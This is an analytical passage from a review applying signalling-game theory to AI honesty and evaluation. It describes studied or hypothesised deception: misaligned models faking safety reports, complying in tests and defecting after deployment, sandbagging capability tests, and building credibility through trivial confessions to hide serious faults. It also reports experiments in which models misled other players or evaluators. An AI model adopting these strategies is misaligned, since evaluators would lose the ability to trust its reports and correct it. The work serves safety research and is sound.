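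The escalator resembles Sally's endless inflation of her reports, but it destroys little information if the receiver always knows the current code. In the simulations, both parties earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. Both gain because the sender's expected loss still equals the receiver's plus b². A platform whose interests differ from its users' could therefore do better with a learning algorithm than with the best equilibrium code, even if it could calculate that code.

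Reducing experiments more slowly helps when interests agree, but when the payoff was biased, it eventually made the final cycle worse for the sender. A designer who does not know whether a bias exists therefore has to weigh the risk of reducing experiments too quickly against the risk of reducing them too slowly.

These results depend heavily on how fast the receiver learns. Calvano and colleagues show that their proofs still hold if the receiver has to learn the code, provided it learns much faster than the sender. They conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would get less information. The sender would be adjusting to outdated responses, so it would tend to overcorrect and send increasingly extreme messages, and the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling. The researchers have not tested this. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver also had to learn, and their agents settled at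 equilibria that were less informative when the bias was larger, but the two studies differ in other ways too, so this result is only loosely relevant.

A receiver could also try to train the sender by penalising unwanted messages. Calvano and colleagues expect that a patient receiver could eventually get the code it prefers this way, at least if the sender gives some weight to future payoffs. A single host on a rental platform has no such influence, because the algorithm learns from thousands of other hosts.

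### Advice from a sender that commits in advance

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a sender that first commits to how often it will give honest advice. This is not cheap talk, because the sender is committed, like the politicians in Ederer and Min's example. In the paper's simplest case, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. One third of students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. Without commitment, the recruiter would hire nobody. If the professor commits to recommending every strong student and half the weak ones, the recruiter is just willing to hire everyone recommended, so the professor places two thirds of all students.

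Learning algorithms came close to this solution. The professor's algorithm mostly settled on one of two policies. Under the first, the professor recommended all strong students and 45 per cent of weak ones. Under the second, the professor recommended no strong students and 55 per cent of weak ones, so the absence of a recommendation became the good sign. On average the professor earned 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06.

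Sreenivas and Larson then varied the conflict of interest in a 10-by-10 grid that contained an apple and a diamond, each of which reappeared elsewhere when the receiver collected it. The receiver gained 1 for each apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender gained cos θ for each apple and sin θ for each diamond. At θ = 0 degrees, the two had the same interests. At 90 degrees the sender cared only about diamonds, and at 180 degrees it lost 1 for every apple. The sender saw the whole grid and advised the receiver on each move. Before each episode, it chose the probability p of recommending the best move for the receiver instead of the best move for itself. The receiver learned whether to follow the advice. The table shows the receiver's average reward, which is about 20 less than the number of apples collected, apparently because moving reduces the reward.

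| Angle between rewards | Receiver sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver sees about 50% of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 31.8 |
| No advice | −20.8 | 11.7 |

The same angle does far more damage when the receiver can see little for itself. In theory, the sender gives only as much honest advice as it needs to keep the receiver listening. If the receiver earns U₀ alone, V_R from advice that serves the receiver and V_S from advice that serves the sender, the sender's best choice is

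p = (U₀ − V_S)/(V_R − V_S)

or 0 if this is negative. At 90 degrees, the rewards in the table imply a p of roughly 0.3 for the receiver that sees half the grid. For the receiver that sees a tenth, p is 0, because even self-serving advice is better than none. The learning senders did typically choose 0 when the receiver saw little and higher values when it saw more, although the values fell as the angle grew.

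The formula also implies that the better-sighted receiver should earn no more than it could alone, but at 90 degrees it earned about three times as much. One likely reason is that it could compare each piece of advice with what it saw, whereas the formula assumes that it follows all advice or none. The gains at 180 degrees also need caution, because any advice that sent the receiver steadily across the grid could have helped. Without advice, it moved at random whenever it saw no apple.

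Payment can make advice more honest without making the receiver better off. When the sender could demand a share of the receiver's reward, it benefited from the apples the receiver collected. At 60 degrees, the receiver with poor sight collected 46 apples instead of 31, but its reward after payment fell from 11.0 to 3.8.

### Language models that add their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 messages. In each prompt, they gave the model a state to six decimal places and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and asked for one short message to a receiver. In some prompts they also told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in others they told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

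The researchers measured information by dividing the scale into 20 equal parts and calculating the share of uncertainty about the correct part that the messages removed. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages.

| Bias b | Information in models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Sender's median loss | Sender's loss under full revelation | Sender's loss in the best equilibrium |
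|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

The messages carried less information as the bias rose, as theory predicts, but still far more than in equilibrium. People over-communicate too, but these models went much further. They typically reported the state plus the bias, so if the state was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, the message was "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

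A level-1 sender also adds the bias. However, the prompts asked only for a message, so "0.62" might be a false claim about the state or an open request for the sender's preferred action. Either way, a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so a constant offset loses no information. The decline to 0.82 must therefore come from messages that departed from the rule or from errors in decoding them.

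A receiver could make good use of the reports without knowing the exact bias. If the models always followed the rule, a receiver that knew only the five possible biases could subtract their average, 0.05, from every report and have an expected loss of 0.0020, less than 3 per cent of its loss without any message. Even a receiver that took every report at face value would do better than in the best equilibrium, because it would in effect be delegating the decision.

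### Whether the models could have been vaguer

None of the eight models used the equilibrium code without a hint. In a separate set of prompts, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four models trained to reason before answering then often stated one of its intervals correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The other four models almost never did.

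A model that states a correct interval may have recalled the well-known formula, which was probably in its training data, rather than worked out the equilibrium. To check this, the researchers told the models a false number of intervals, two more than the maximum possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent and otherwise tended to send labels such as "Interval 9". This is some evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash calculates the equilibrium itself, but it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 does.

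The reasoning models could identify the conflict, and when asked outside the game which actions the sender and receiver preferred, they gave both correctly 91 per cent of the time. Vague messages would have gained them little, though, because the receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages at each bias. If a model added 0.12 to every report, the procedure learned to subtract it, and the model lost much less than it would have with the two-interval code. When the researchers supplied the equilibrium's size, the model's own loss rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

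Any general change in a model's code also changed how the receiver interpreted its messages. This gave the model the benefit of commitment, which Sally lacks. The experiment therefore does not show what these models would do if vagueness or further exaggeration increased their payoff.

A receiver can also easily miss information in a message. The original decoding procedure read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and placed it on the same scale as reports such as "0.51". It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.17 at a bias of 0.01, although 80 per cent of the model's messages stated the exact equilibrium intervals. Correcting the procedure raised the score to 0.54. Another procedure compared the general meaning of the texts but ignored the numbers, which made almost complete revelation look like babbling.

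Language models also reveal more than theory predicts in a business version of the game. A manufacturer with a private demand forecast sends a message to a supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. Standard theory predicts babbling, but people communicated in an earlier experiment by Özer and colleagues. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the experiment with language models in both roles. For six models, each extra unit in the forecast raised the message by 0.39 to 0.99 units, and each extra unit in the message raised capacity by 0.20 to 0.63 units. These slopes show that information passed but don't measure how much, because a supplier could work out the exact forecast from a sender that always reported 0.4 times its value.

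### Games in which models mislead

Other experiments have produced much less honest messages. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play games with two actions per player. Each model chose an action and sent a free-form message to the other player, who then chose without seeing the model's action. No prompt told the model to deceive. In matching pennies, the model loses if the other player believes a true message about its choice and wins if that player believes a false one.

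All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in matching pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero, though this difference remained significant in only four after correction for multiple comparisons. Eleven also misreported more often when the other player had yet to choose than when it had already chosen and the message could not affect the result. Reminding models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight.

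The highest rate of misreporting in matching pennies was about 50 per cent. If both actions are equally common and each is misreported at that rate, the messages carry no information, which is the babbling that theory predicts when interests are completely opposed. Messages that were false 20 per cent of the time would carry 0.28 bits each, and messages that were always false would carry the full bit, because the other player could reverse them.

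The results give weaker support to the idea that honesty rises with common interest. Taylor and Bergen also used a stag hunt, in which both players do best if they cooperate but each has a safe alternative. Only four models misreported significantly more in matching pennies than in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, models chose the safe action and then announced the cooperative one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Messages about actions can also affect play without revealing any hidden state. In Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), such messages made models' choices steadier over repeated rounds.

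Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their honesty more to the situation. Qwen and Mistral models with extra training in reasoning also misreported more in matching pennies than the ordinary versions did. But developers change many things when they train a reasoning model, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) gave four models the part of Maya, a restaurant adviser in Honolulu. Her client, played by another model, wants authentic food, which Luau serves. Maya earns a 20 per cent commission if the client books at Coco, an overpriced tourist restaurant. Even without instructions to mislead, three of the four models recommended Coco in most trials when the client fully trusted Maya and both could see past consultations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85 per cent. GPT-4o,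 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B recommended Coco less often in some other conditions, but nearly always persuaded the client when they did.

Pham writes the players' payoffs in Sobel and Crawford's form, but the experiment does not test their prediction. Luau is always the authentic restaurant, so there is no variation in the state for a message to convey, and the commission never changes, so the bias is fixed too. The supposedly neutral prompt also told the model to balance Maya's business needs against her reputation, and said that people had criticised her for recommending only her sponsors. A model that recommends Coco may be playing this character faithfully.

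In Pham's other game, the prompt told a model that insecure code had left it misaligned and that another model would decide whether to deploy or terminate it. It also listed the points for each outcome. All four models chose to deceive the evaluator in every trial, although they could have confessed. Again, the prompt supplied the misalignment, the threat and the reward, and there were few trials.

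### Why the prompted models differ

These results probably differ from those of Hasani Balyani and colleagues partly because the sender loses more by being honest. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 by revealing the state and about 0.098 if the receiver learns nothing, so it mostly benefits when the receiver is well informed. In matching pennies, a sender is certain to lose if it reveals the truth and the other player believes it, and Maya gives up her whole commission if she recommends Luau. A model reporting a number on a scale can also shift its report slightly, which it cannot do when choosing between two restaurants. But the studies used different models and very different prompts, so we cannot tell from them which of these differences matters most.

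Calvano and colleagues' algorithm sends a message less often after that message has earned it less. These prompts only describe a payoff to a language model. A model that disregards the description loses nothing, and its behaviour in the next trial does not change. The near-complete revelation in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment might reflect training in honesty or a tendency to add the numbers in a prompt. Neither explanation predicts what a model would say if its training had rewarded it for getting receivers to take higher actions.

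A more direct test would train a language model with rewards that depend on the receiver's action, and vary both the bias and how quickly the receiver adapts. If the receiver adapted slowly, the model could gain by exaggerating more, as Sally does once Rayco starts to discount her reports. But exaggerating more wouldn't help the model if the receiver adapted immediately, and its messages could remain informative even as their meanings changed.

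## How misaligned must a model be before its reports stop helping an evaluator?

Evaluators deciding whether to release an AI model can ask it about its work or about itself. The model is then the sender and the evaluators are the receiver. The state is whatever the evaluators cannot see, such as a flaw in a program the model wrote or how it would act without supervision. Their possible actions are to deploy the model, retrain it or restrict what it may do.

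*Misalignment* is a difference between the outcomes a model acts to bring about and those its evaluators want. Conflict in a signalling game is the narrower difference, in each state, between the action that best serves the model's aims and the action the evaluators would choose if they knew the state. Saying that a model "wants" deployment means only that deployment serves its aims, whether or not it has anything like desires. The conflict over a particular question may be absent for a badly misaligned model and severe for a nearly aligned one.

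### Why the answer depends on the question

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) give an AI the payoffs from Sobel and Crawford's game, with a bias b that the evaluators may not know. The state might be a software flaw and the action a patch. If the question is how much further testing a program needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, a model with a constant bias of 0.04 towards more or less testing can still remove 84 per cent of the variance through its reports. The reports become uninformative only when the bias reaches 0.25.

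When a question has only two answers, such as "Are you safe to deploy?", a small change in the model's aims can matter much more. Suppose the evaluators gain 1 by deploying a safe model, lose 1 by deploying an unsafe one and get 0 if they restrict it. The model has the same payoffs, plus a bonus g whenever they deploy it. If g is 0.9, an unsafe model would get −0.1 from deployment, so it prefers restriction and says that it is unsafe. If g is 1.1, it would get 0.1, so it says that it is safe. Safe and unsafe models then give the same answer, so the evaluators learn nothing from it, even if the model shares all their other values.

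The drop is less sudden when danger comes in degrees. Suppose the danger x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and deployment is worth 0.5 − x to the evaluators and 0.5 + g − x to the model, where g is the gap between their interests. The model recommends deployment whenever x is below 0.5 + g. If g is less than 0.5, the evaluators do best to follow its recommendation, but they lose a fraction 4g² of the value of full information. That is 4 per cent at g = 0.1 and 25 per cent at g = 0.25. At g = 0.5 they lose all of it, because the model then recommends deployment whatever the danger.

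The same model may report honestly on a bug. If a program it wrote keeps crashing, fixing the right line serves both the model's goals and the evaluators', and a false report would leave the program broken. But if the evaluators also count each bug the model reports as a reason not to deploy it, the model has an incentive to hide bugs.

### When the evaluators do not know what the model wants

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's outputs are unsafe and the model can tell which. An aligned model says so, while a misaligned one calls every output safe. If the evaluators think the model is aligned with probability λ, the chance that an output is unsafe after the model has called it safe is

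0.2(1 − λ)/(1 − 0.2λ)

| Probability that the model is aligned | Risk after "safe" | Information in the report, out of 0.72 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 0.05 |

When the probability λ is 0.7, a report of "safe" cuts the risk from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. When λ is 0.1, it cuts the risk only to about 18 per cent. Whether the report is useful depends on how much risk the evaluators will accept. If they release outputs with a risk of up to 10 per cent, a "safe" report is enough when λ is at least 0.56. If they accept a risk of only 1 per cent, λ has to be at least 0.96.

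A report of "unsafe" is believable at any λ above 0, because only an aligned model sends that report. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) finds a similar asymmetry among financial analysts whose incentives investors do not know. Under certain conditions, analysts who share investors' interests can credibly convey bad news but never good news. The paper also finds that any uncertainty about incentives rules out full revelation.

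### Asking a model whether it is misaligned

An evaluator learns nothing from hearing "safe" when the unsafe state is misalignment itself. In the previous example, all the information came from aligned models admitting faults, but an aligned model has no misalignment to admit. It truthfully says that it is aligned, and a misaligned model that wants deployment says the same. An evaluator who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of misalignment therefore still thinks so after hearing the answer.

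Many real questions fall between these two cases, because some faults are accidents and others result from misalignment. With λ still at 0.7 and the overall share of unsafe outputs still at 20 per cent, a report of "safe" leaves a 7 per cent risk if aligned and misaligned models are equally prone to faults. The risk is 14 per cent if 10 per cent of an aligned model's outputs are unsafe and 43 per cent of a misaligned one's are. If only misaligned models produce unsafe outputs, the risk stays at 20 per cent. A model's report is therefore better evidence that its code has no accidental errors than that it has no deliberate backdoor.

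This argument assumes that every misaligned model wants to pass the evaluation. A model whose only fault is that it flatters users may have no reason to hide this, and a model that wanted to be retrained would report its own faults.

Evaluators can also watch what a model does. In a simple game from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), evaluators test one copy of an AI and deploy a second copy if they like the result. If they don't deploy it, both sides get 0. After deployment, the AI gets 1 if it takes its preferred action, and the evaluators get 1 or −1 depending on what it does. A misaligned AI that can recognise a test complies during the test and defects after deployment, so its compliance gives evaluators no more information than its reports do.

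A misaligned model that cannot tell a test from deployment has to defect with the same probability p in both. Suppose it gains nothing by complying and the evaluators deploy it only if it passes. Its chance of passing one test and then defecting in deployment is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so it fails the test half the time. If it had to pass nine tests, its best p would be 0.1. Compliance is informative here because a model that imitates an aligned one in tests must also imitate it in deployment.

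### Honesty that earns trust

A model's record may reveal misalignment that the evaluator could not detect by asking about it directly. In the example with λ = 0.7, suppose the model calls ten outputs in a row safe. An aligned model would do this only 11 per cent of the time, while a misaligned one always would. The probability that the model is aligned falls to 0.20, and the risk for each output climbs back to 16 per cent. A single "unsafe" report would prove that the model was aligned, so a misaligned model that understands the situation has a reason to admit some faults.

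Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can benefit from exploiting that reputation. Suppose a model has a trivial fault now and will have a serious one later. Suppose also that the evaluators will learn the truth about the first fault before they ask about the second, and will not believe the model again if they catch it lying. If being believed later is worth more to a misaligned model than hiding the trivial fault now, it will admit that fault and then lie about the serious one.

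The evaluators learn about the trivial fault but nothing about the model's motives, because an aligned model would have admitted it too. λ stays at 0.7 however many such faults the model admits. A record of honesty is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model might have lied on the same questions.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning adviser lie. In its model, an adviser receives a slightly unreliable signal of whether the state is 0 or 1. A good adviser shares the decision maker's preferences, while a bad one always wants a higher action. The adviser reports to the decision maker twice, and the decision maker learns the true state after each decision.

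On the second occasion the adviser no longer has a reason to protect their reputation, so in the informative equilibrium a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one always says "1". On the first occasion, a bad adviser must say "1" more often than a good one in any informative equilibrium, so saying "1" damages the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. A good adviser who wants to influence later decisions may therefore say "0" after seeing a 1. If later decisions matter enough to the good adviser, no informative equilibrium exists on the first occasion.

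An aligned model that cared about future influence would have the same reason to call a safe output unsafe. Evaluators who often heard such false alarms would have less reason to act on real ones. Morris finds that judging advisers by their early advice makes bad advisers less biased and helps reveal who they are. It can also do harm by leading good advisers to lie, and any of these three effects can be the largest.

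### Whether it helps to know the bias

Learning a model's bias does not necessarily make its reports more informative. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares advice from experts who must disclose their bias with advice from experts who don't have to. In many settings, both the expert and the decision maker can do better without disclosure.

The uniform-quadratic game shows why. Suppose the sender's bias is equally likely to be 0.25 upwards or 0.25 downwards, only the sender knows which, and it can say only "high" or "low". A sender with an upward bias says "high" when the state is above 0.25, and one with a downward bias says it when the state is above 0.75. The receiver cannot tell which bias the sender has, so it chooses 0.69 after "high" and 0.31 after "low". Those responses are equally far from 0.5, so neither type of sender gains by moving its cutoff. The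 table compares this equilibrium with the best one when the receiver knows the direction of the bias.

| Size of the bias | Variance removed if the direction is known | Variance removed by two messages if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 58% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

A receiver that knows the direction of the sender's bias discounts the report, which encourages the sender to exaggerate more, as it did with Sally and Rayco. If the receiver doesn't know the direction, it can't tell whether to adjust the report up or down.

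*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds another drawback of disclosure when an expert may stay silent because it knows nothing. If the decision maker knows that the expert has an upward bias, they suspect a silent expert of hiding a low state, so they lower the action too far when the expert is uninformed. Disclosure hurts the decision maker when the bias is small.

An evaluator that can limit a model's actions does benefit from knowing the model's bias, b. With the quadratic payoffs, the best cap on a fully capable model's actions is again 1 − b. Suppose b is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. Without a cap, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.080. The best single cap for both cases, 0.72, lowers the loss to 0.044. Knowing b before choosing the cap lowers it further to 0.037, so most of the improvement in this example comes from having a cap at all.

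Known motives also help a model make credible comparisons. A model that wants evaluators to think well of two programs could compare them credibly, just as the seller of two goods could. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an informative equilibrium still exists when evaluators don't know the model's exact motive, as long as the number of possible motives is finite and smaller than the number of quantities to report on. The result does not cover motives that vary continuously, like a seller's private margins.

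### How much to rely on a possible opponent

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that either shares the evaluator's aims or has exactly opposite ones. For example, a hospital knows that 40 per cent of patients need a treatment, but not which ones. It gains 1 by treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 by treating one who does not. The hospital asks the AI how a new attribute, which 40 per cent of patients have, relates to needing the treatment. The AI can lie, but its report must be consistent with 40 per cent of patients needing the treatment.

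In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. A misaligned AI can report instead that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the other patients do. This report also implies that 40 per cent of all patients need treatment, so the hospital cannot detect the lie. It treats the other 60 per cent, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

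The hospital can reduce its risk by giving the AI an attribute that marks slightly less than 20 per cent of patients. To get the hospital to treat the other patients, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than the known total. The AI can therefore influence only the treatment of the marked patients, and the hospital gains or loses at most about 0.2.

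If α is the probability that the AI is misaligned, relying on it fully is worth 0.4 − α, using the smaller attribute is worth 0.2 − 0.4α, and ignoring the AI is worth 0. The hospital should rely on the AI fully if α is below one third, use the smaller attribute if α is between one third and one half, and ignore the AI if α is above one half. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the upper threshold is one half whatever share of patients need treatment. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of every group need it, using the smaller attribute is never strictly best.

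The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If treating a healthy patient did nine times as much harm as a correct treatment did good, and few patients needed treatment, the threshold would be one tenth. The calculation also considers only two extremes, an aligned AI paired with an attribute that predicts need perfectly and a misaligned AI paired with the attribute that lets it do the most damage. A less useful attribute would make an aligned AI less valuable, while an AI whose aims were not exactly opposed to the evaluator's would do less harm. The threshold for real evaluators could therefore be higher or lower than one half.

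Bergemann and colleagues study a milder conflict, in which evaluators test an AI's capability and then cap its actions. The AI can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on the test, which is called *sandbagging*, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. Suppose a weak model can take actions up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.05, while a strong one can take actions up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The evaluators would like to cap the strong model at 0.6 and let the weak one go up to 0.7. But then the strong model can sandbag to get the looser cap.

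If the biases are swapped, the ideal caps become 0.6 for the weak model and 0.95 for the strong one. The strong model then gains nothing by sandbagging, and the weak one cannot pass the harder test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias falls with capability, evaluators can do as well as if they knew each model's bias and capability. When bias rises with capability, test scores don't help, and evaluators do best to set one cap for every model. The proof assumes that evaluators commit to their rule and know how bias varies with capability, and that the AI sees the state perfectly.

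In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Eric Yachbes and Eva Tardos ask how much a user can gain from an AI that is certainly misaligned. The state is a list of n facts, each 0 or 1, and the user wants to correctly guess as many as possible. The AI's objective is for the user to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the truth is. It commits in advance to a signalling rule that the user knows.

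If the user would get R₀ facts right on average without help, then under any rule that is best for the AI the user gets at most

(n + R₀)/2

The AI's signals can therefore close at most half the gap between the user's unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy. Since an unaided user can always get at least half the facts right on average, the signals can improve on unaided accuracy by at most 50 per cent.

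When the facts are independent, the AI's reports do not improve the user's decisions. Suppose an AI reports on ten program components, each ready with probability 0.3, and wants the user to accept as many as possible. Without help, the user rejects them all and is right about seven on average. The AI recommends every component that is ready and three sevenths of those that are not. A component it recommends is then ready with probability one half, just enough for the user to accept it. On average, the user accepts six components, three of them wrongly, and correctly rejects four, so the user is still right about seven.

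When the facts are related, a signal about one also changes what the user believes about others. The AI may then be unable to keep the user exactly undecided about every fact it wants accepted, so the user can gain. In one example with six related facts, the user's score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26 per cent. The largest possible improvement is at least that much and at most 50 per cent, but a particular user may gain nothing. These figures also assume that the AI has committed to its rule, which an AI answering an evaluator's questions usually has not done.

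### Whose interest the game should use

So far the payoffs have been the model's own. A second view is that the relevant payoff is whatever training rewarded. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI's preferences can be taken literally, as its rewards, or as shorthand for coherent behaviour. They add that false reports could arise because a model understands that its answers affect its later treatment, or because selection produces the same pattern without that understanding. If developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the remaining models will tend to misbehave only where oversight is weak.

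Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show how training could produce biased reports from a model with no goal to deceive. They call an answer honest if it states what the model considers most probable. In one of their examples, developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's judgements as feedback. The model could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward as long as the engineer is right, but the second calls faulty code correct when the faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

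Two theorems apply to models that choose the best policy for their training objective under any change in their environment. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every such model reports what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce this behaviour, provided the method does not favour any of the models that do equally well in training. The second theorem shows that this risk exists, but not how likely it is, and it does not cover methods that select models by examining their internal workings. Both theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world using the same variables.

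On this reading, the conflict is the gap between what the evaluators would mark as true and what is true. It appears only where they make mistakes, which is often where they most need help. A model that had learned to predict their judgements could correctly answer every question they could check and still provide no information beyond what they would have concluded themselves.

Whether such a report counts as deception depends on the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to act as though a false proposition were true but does not operate that way itself. A model that called faulty code correct, but avoided the faulty function when it ran the code, would meet this definition even if it had no intentions. Searcy and Nowicki's definition for animals also requires the sender to benefit, and here the only possible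 benefit is the reward the model received in training.

The two readings make different predictions. If the model's own goal shapes its answers, they should change when it learns that they will no longer affect deployment. If the model is repeating what training rewarded, learning this need not change its answers, but changing the feedback during training should. On the first reading, a model with harmless aims will report honestly on deployment, while on the second, even a model with no aims beyond answering questions can mislead evaluators who made systematic errors when they trained it.

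Applying these games to a real model's reports requires several further assumptions. The model must have accurate information about the state, although it may have none about how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Its preferences must stay stable across questions, and it must correctly predict how the evaluators will use each answer. The evaluators must know which biases are possible and how likely they are, and must discount the reports to match. The cheap-talk results also assume that the evaluators have only the model's reports to rely on. Penalties, checks or a second model can keep reports honest under greater conflict. Equilibrium results assume that each side has adjusted to the other, but a model may answer a new evaluator's questions only once. Before the two sides adjust, a biased model may reveal much more than equilibrium allows, as the models that simply added their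 bias to the state did, or it may mislead evaluators who take its answers at face value.

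## How reliable are trained models' reports about themselves in tests?

No published study appears to have trained models to different degrees of misalignment and measured how much information their reports carry. The closest evidence comes from tests that differ in what a model gains or loses by reporting honestly. An admission can earn a reward, break an instruction or bring a penalty, depending on the test. In two of the tests, developers rewarded or penalised the model's reports during training rather than only describing a payoff in a prompt, so the results show what models learn from such payoffs.

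### A separate reward for honesty

During reinforcement learning, developers usually combine everything they want from an answer, such as accuracy, style and safety, into a single reward. If a model cheats on a task and the grader does not notice, admitting it could only lower that reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that removes this disincentive. After the model answers, it is asked to write a *confession*, a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

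Suppose a model has cheated and earned a reward of 1 for its answer, and that a confession earns w if it convinces the judge. The judge accepts an honest admission with probability p and a false denial with probability q. If an admission also cost the model its first reward, honesty would pay only when

w(p − q) ≥ 1

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, w would have to be at least 2.5. When the two rewards are separate, the model keeps the reward of 1 whatever it confesses, so honesty earns it more whenever p is greater than q, however small w is. The confession reward now favours telling the evaluators what they want to know, which is whether the model cheated, but cheating still earns as much reward as before. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which offenders can turn themselves in, collect the reward and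 keep what they gained from the offence.

They expect p, the chance that a true admission convinces the judge, to exceed q, the chance that a false denial does. Their reason is that cheating is easier to admit than to deny convincingly. In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem. An honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and an attempt to trick the grader has a 50 per cent chance, so the model earns more reward on average by cheating. Once it has cheated, it can show the judge how. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the cheating is the better choice as long as the judge believes the admission more often than that.

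OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, invented facts and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of trials. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if it broke them in half the trials, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

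In another experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not it was correct, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until they reported nearly all the model's failures. This supports the argument that p can exceed q even with a poor judge, at least for faults that are easy to point out.

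Hard-to-find faults are a more difficult case. A judge can check an admission by looking at the fault the model has identified, but to check a claim that nothing is wrong, it has to search the whole answer. If the judge accepted 95 per cent of false denials but only 90 per cent of honest admissions, training would favour denial. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about these tests, but the judge has no independent record of which answers broke the rules, so a model could also learn to confess only what a judge would recognise as a fault. Friedl and colleagues describe this problem for any training that relies on fallible feedback.

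Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before it the model seldom accused itself falsely. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that its behaviour had violated an objective, rather than that it was unsure.

In one test, which measured sandbagging, the result appeared to be the opposite. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues inspected the failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An evaluator would most need to know that motive,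 although the format of the confession may have encouraged the model to omit it.

Separate rewards also cannot remove every conflict of interest. Developers who read a confession may retrain the model or decide not to release it, so a model whose goals would be helped by deployment still has a reason not to confess.

### Admitting a hidden objective

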